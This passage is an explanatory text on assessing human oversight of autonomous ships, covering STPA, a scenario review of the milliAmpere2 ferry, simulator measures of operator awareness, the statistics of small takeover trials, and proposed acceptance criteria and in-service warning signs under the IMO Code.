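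System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works. On the *Manawanui*, for example, the thrusters and the autopilot operated according to their settings. The IMO Code mentions STPA as a possible risk assessment method. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps, which are applied here to the earlier crossing example.

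1. Name the losses to prevent. Here it is a collision.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back. The officer gives orders to the navigation system, the system moves the rudder, and the display and the window show the officer the result.
3. Take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, and what would prevent it.

The table covers one control action, the officer taking control from the system.

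| How it is unsafe | Example | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer doesn't take control when needed | The system turns towards a wooden boat it has missed | The display doesn't show what the system has detected | Mark every detected object |
| The officer takes control when not needed | The officer interrupts a correct turn and steers back towards the other ship | The display doesn't give the reason for the turn | Show the current manoeuvre and its purpose first |
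| The officer takes control too late | The ships are two miles apart before the officer acts | The company set the alert by distance, for slower traffic | Set alerts by time |
| The officer gives control back too soon | The system returns to its track before the other ship has passed | The system has no record of why the officer turned | Make the system check the traffic before it resumes its route |

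STPA doesn't need accident statistics, which hardly exist for autonomous ships. But it doesn't estimate probabilities, so a long list of unsafe actions doesn't mean that a design is dangerous.

The analyst still has to explain why a competent officer would do any of these things. Zhang and colleagues describe STPA-Cog, a version of STPA that adds a model of the operator's thinking. It distinguishes an officer who never saw the alert from one who saw it but misjudged it, and from one who judged it correctly but pressed the wrong button. Analysts need to check predictions like these against what people do. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and Utne (2024) used data from shore-control experiments to study such errors.

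Other methods, such as the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), start from the task. SHERPA breaks a job into small steps and identifies the errors likely at each one. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, applied it to a remote control centre that did not yet exist, when the design would still have been easy to change.

The European Maritime Safety Agency's Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which the Code also mentions, rates each scenario by its worst outcome, the ship's exposure to it and the strength of the safeguards. The officer in the centre can count as a safeguard, but the rating has to allow for response time and workload. A company that claims its officer would prevent a collision should therefore have to show how quickly its officers respond, which a paper assessment can't establish.

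### The milliAmpere2 review

In a scenario review, the people who design, build and use a control room work through one event minute by minute. In *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel*, Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein (2022) adapted CRIOP, a method from the oil and gas industry, to review a prototype shore control station for *milliAmpere2*, a small autonomous passenger ferry for an urban canal in Norway. The ferry's designers had planned for a safety operator on board, and the participants considered what would happen if that person moved ashore.

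Twelve people took part in a two-hour online workshop. They included mariners, engineers, designers and people with control room experience, and four were on the project's own design and engineering team. In the scenario, a partly submerged log floats in the ferry's path. The ferry stops, holds its position and notifies the operator, who can take over with a joystick.

The researchers drew the events on a timeline and showed screenshots of what the operator would see. At each event, the group asked what could go wrong, what the operator would want to do, and what would happen if the information was missing or misleading. They found gaps that the earlier hazard analysis had not identified:

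- The plan for the ferry did not define the shore operator's responsibilities or list the situations that required intervention.
- The project had no overall plan for alarms, and messages appeared in a lower corner of the screen where the operator could miss them.
- The picture had no box around the log to show which object the ferry had detected.
- If the ferry dropped anchor, nobody had planned how to collect the passengers or resume the service.
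- Operators had no procedure for reporting near-accidents.

The small size of the group hardly matters for findings such as the missing plan for stranded passengers, which is a serious fault whether one person or 12 notice it. It matters more for the suggested remedies. Nobody in the workshop had worked as a shore operator on such a ferry, because the job did not exist yet, and people with time to discuss a problem may describe better decisions than they would make alone. A full CRIOP study usually takes several days and covers several scenarios. This one did not cover a second ferry calling for help at the same time.

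Hoem and colleagues think the review is easier to follow than STPA and involves operators more directly. They also point to an earlier STPA of two autonomous ferries that excluded the shore centre and so neglected the operator as a source of risk. A company can use STPA to search more systematically for unsafe orders, then use the review to check whether an officer would have the information to avoid them.

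### What to measure in a simulator

Endsley's situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT) tests what an officer knows at a particular moment. The instructor freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and questions the officer. In the crossing example, the instructor might ask where the nearest ship is, whether the container ship must give way, and how close the two ships will pass. The instructor then compares the answers with the simulator's record.

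SAGAT, which freezes a simulation to ask officers what they know about the situation, can change the awareness it measures, because an officer who has answered one set of questions knows what to watch for next. Endsley reported in 1995 that the freezes had no measurable effect on fighter pilots' performance in simulated combat. But those pilots were already busy, and on a quiet watch the first freeze may make a bored officer more alert, so it is better to freeze a long session only once, near the end. Officers also score lower on SAGAT if they haven't memorised a distance, even when they know exactly where to read it.

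NASA-TLX is a workload questionnaire in which the officer rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration after the session. It is cheap to use, and its scores are easy to compare between two displays, but rating the whole session at once can hide two frantic minutes in a dull half hour. A low score may also mean either that the officer was comfortably in control or that they had stopped paying attention.

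Eye tracking records attention without interrupting it. In *Eye Tracking for Assessment of Situational Awareness in Bridge Resource Management Training*, Atik (2019) tracked the gaze of 15 officers and 30 cadets during a 13-minute exercise in heavy traffic. One vessel was approaching from behind on the starboard side. The median officer looked at it for 15 seconds, the median third-year cadet for less than 2, and the median first-year cadet not at all. The third-year cadets looked at the ship's instruments and controls for about 31 seconds, compared with 7 for the officers.

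These differences are probably exaggerated. Atik counted only the time before each person's first action, within the first five minutes, so anyone who turned early had less time to look at anything. The software also failed to analyse ten recordings, all from officers and third-year cadets who had paced around the bridge, as officers on watch commonly do. An assessor should check that a tracker works for people who move about before relying on its averages.

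Instructors more often judge awareness by watching. Atik illustrates the problem with two studies of anaesthetists. Observers using hidden video estimated that anaesthetists spent 5% of their time looking at the patient monitor, while eye trackers in the other study put it at 30%. The studies involved different people, but the gap is large. Lynch's thesis develops a list of behaviours for observers to look for in teams of people and machines, including whether people confirm messages and back each other up. Such a list gives two observers a better chance of agreeing.

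Response time and the closest distance to other ships are harder to dispute, but neither shows what the officer understood. An experienced officer may avoid a collision out of habit, or another ship may turn away first. The distance can also change little when an officer acts late. In the crossing example, each minute of delay before the 40-degree turn reduces the passing distance by only about 0.12 miles, so an officer who turns 30 seconds late will pass at almost the same distance as one who turns on time. An assessor should record both figures and ask the officer why they acted.

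In *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System*, Ronca, Uflaz and colleagues (2023) recreated a 2008 collision in the Dover Strait in a bridge simulator. Thirteen mariners faced it alone and another 13 with a lookout. The researchers planned to compare reaction times and collisions, and recorded electrical activity in the brain to estimate workload, stress and attention. The mariners working alone had higher estimated stress and workload, and lower estimated attention.

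This matters for companies that want autonomous navigation to replace the second person on watch. However, the same lookout served in every session and reported every target consistently, which real lookouts may not do at four in the morning. A company could add a third group of officers, with the navigation system in place of the lookout, to see whether they do as well as the pairs.

### How little a small trial proves

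Suppose 34 officers each take over once in a simulator, and none fails. (That is the number of navigators who took part in the transparency experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues, which did not test takeovers.) If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of 34 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁴. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/34) ≈ 8.4%

So the true failure rate could still be about 8%, or one failed takeover in 12. This is the 95% upper bound, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

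| Takeovers, none failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 34 | 8.4% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single failure raises the number of takeovers needed to show a rate below 1% from about 300 to about 470.

Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. A ship that needs help six times a day, as in the earlier staffing example, makes about 2,190 calls a year, so officers would fail on about 22 of them. Many of these failures would be harmless because the ship could wait. If a fallback state also dealt safely with 99 of every 100 failures, about one unhandled failure would remain every four and a half years. That holds only if whatever delayed the officer doesn't also disable the fallback. Testing two independent safeguards to 1% each is far more practical than running the 30,000 takeovers needed to show that officers alone fail less than once in 10,000.

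Using the same people repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one officer in 20 always fails, perhaps because they misunderstand the controls, and the rest always succeed. If 30 officers did ten takeovers each, there is a 21% chance that the group would include no one who fails. The trial would then record 300 successes, although the true failure rate is 5%.

Comparisons between small groups are just as weak. If three of 17 officers miss a boat without a new display and one of 17 misses it with the display, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 60% of the time.

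Small trials are good at finding common faults. If a confusing button misleads one officer in five, a trial with 12 officers has a 93% chance of exposing it. A company should therefore run several small trials while it can still change the design, and save a long series of takeovers for the final version.

### Three objections to simulator evidence

People in a simulator expect trouble, so they watch more closely and respond faster than they would on an ordinary night. Researchers can reduce this effect by including uneventful sessions. In Atik's exercise, no ship posed a risk of collision, but two of the 15 officers and nine of the 15 first-year cadets changed course anyway. A small turn to starboard was acceptable, but some of the cadets turned to port, which was wrong. Uneventful sessions therefore also test for needless takeovers, which a company would never find if every exercise contained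 an emergency.

A simulator can also make people too trusting. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which most cadets and experienced navigators reported only slight trust in the systems, yet many kept relying on them after someone had tampered with them. This was partly because instructors had set up the equipment, and trainees rarely questioned the instructors' settings. An officer who accepts a false position in a simulator might have checked it at sea. Having officers set up and check the bridge themselves before the exercise would remove some of the doubt about whether they would behave the same way at sea.

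The second objection is that sessions are far shorter than a watch. Longer monitoring made little difference in Veitch and colleagues' experiment, and Mackworth's results suggest that a session of an hour or two would show most of the vigilance decrement. But no session can reproduce the years of reliable service that preceded the *Royal Majesty*'s grounding.

In full-length sessions with one takeover per four-hour watch, 300 takeovers would occupy a simulator day and night for 50 days. A reasonable compromise is to run most takeovers in short sessions and a few dozen in full night watches, then compare the response times. If officers take twice as long at night, the company should base the timing of its alerts on the night response times.

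The third objection is that students often stand in for officers. The gamers tested by Veitch and colleagues did as well overall as the navigators, which supports using people without sea experience for some questions. But Atik found large differences between cadets and officers in a task that depended on watching traffic through the window. Students are probably adequate for testing whether an alert is easy to notice, but not whether officers will understand the traffic. For final acceptance, a company should test the people it intends to put on watch, including the least experienced.

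### Operators in the validation, and trials at sea

Paragraph 9.12.2 of the IMO Code calls for remote operators to be "actively involved in the system validation phase in real-case scenarios" before certification. The aim is to ensure that the system is usable in practice and operationally sound. The paragraph does not specify how many operators should take part, who chooses them or what result would count as a failure. A manufacturer could satisfy a lenient inspector with a short test of one well-rehearsed operator in calm conditions.

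The paragraph also mentions only remote operators. A company whose supervisors stay on the bridge should involve them in the same way, since the Code elsewhere calls for design that accounts for the expected users and their tasks. The test plan should cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, faults and fallback states, so a government can reasonably ask for tests with a false position or a frozen camera picture.

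A government can issue a provisional certificate that lets the ship operate in a set area for a set period during full-scale testing. The company must first have tested the individual systems, and the government must have accepted any simulation results. The ship should also have extra safeguards during the tests, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For example, a ship intended to sail with an empty bridge might keep an officer on the bridge during testing.

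Having an officer on the bridge makes the trial safer but can affect its results, because a supervisor ashore may relax if someone else can prevent an accident. The supervisor and the officer should agree in advance on a limit, such as a predicted passing distance, at which the officer will step in. The company should then count every intervention as a failure of the shore watch, even if no ship came close.

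### Proposed acceptance criteria

Under the Code, the company and the government should agree on criteria for approval, with the aim of matching the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Nobody has measured that level for most of the tasks involved. A company can get a comparison by having some of its officers navigate the same simulated encounters by hand.

The criteria below are proposals. Their numbers are judgement, except that 59 takeovers without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 5%.

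| What to test | Proposed criterion |
|---|---|
| Urgent takeovers | At least 59 officers take over once each, and all are ready to act before the response deadline |
| Takeovers late in a night watch | At least 20 of these takeovers, with the slowest still 30 seconds inside the deadline |
| Knowledge of the traffic | Officers identify the most dangerous ship and the next manoeuvre in nine of ten freezes |
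| Errors without an alert | Officers find a false position or a missed boat at least as often as officers navigating by hand |
| Uneventful sessions | Officers make no unsafe takeover |
| Two ships calling at once | Neither ship passes its deadline without help or a working fallback state |

The company should write down the criteria before the trial. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a late response as bad luck or an unrealistic scenario. If it changes the display or the alerts after a failure, it should start counting successes from zero, because the earlier ones were achieved with a different design.

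A company with only ten officers can't meet the first criterion with its own staff. It could borrow officers from other companies or test each of its own several times, but it should then state how many people took part and draw weaker conclusions. It can also make up for weaker evidence by operating more cautiously, for example by keeping the officer at the controls in traffic for the first year.

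### Warning signs once the ship is in service

Failures will probably be too rare in the first months of service for counting them to be useful, so the company needs measures that change earlier. The most useful is probably the margin at each takeover, which is how much time remained before the deadline when the officer was ready to act. If the typical margin falls from five minutes to two, something has changed even though every takeover succeeded.

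These signs and thresholds are also proposals.

| Sign | Proposed threshold | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| The margin at takeover shrinks | The monthly median falls by a quarter | Rosters, other duties and alert settings |
| An officer finds a danger before the system does | Any case that needed action | Whether the system detected the object at all |
| Officers take over without an alert more often | Twice the usual monthly number | A software update, or a new weakness in the system |
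| Ships pass closer than planned | Three cases in a month | Late turns, or a changed setting |
| A drill takes longer than the acceptance trial did | Any response beyond the deadline | Lost skill, or a changed display |

Small monthly counts also vary by chance. If a centre averages two late responses a month, chance alone will produce five or more in about one month in 19. The company should investigate every dangerous late response, but wait for a pattern before concluding that the arrangement is getting worse.

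A fall to zero in reported events is also worth checking, because officers may have stopped reporting them. The company can compare the officers' reports with the ship's automatic logs. Under the Code, annual surveys should include inspection of operational records as appropriate, so a surveyor could ask for both the reports and the logs and look for events that appear only in the logs.

The company should decide in advance what it will do when a threshold is crossed. It might bring the officer back to the controls, reduce the number of ships per desk or stop using the system in certain waters while it investigates. After a software update or display change, it should repeat the affected simulator tests, because the original results may no longer apply.
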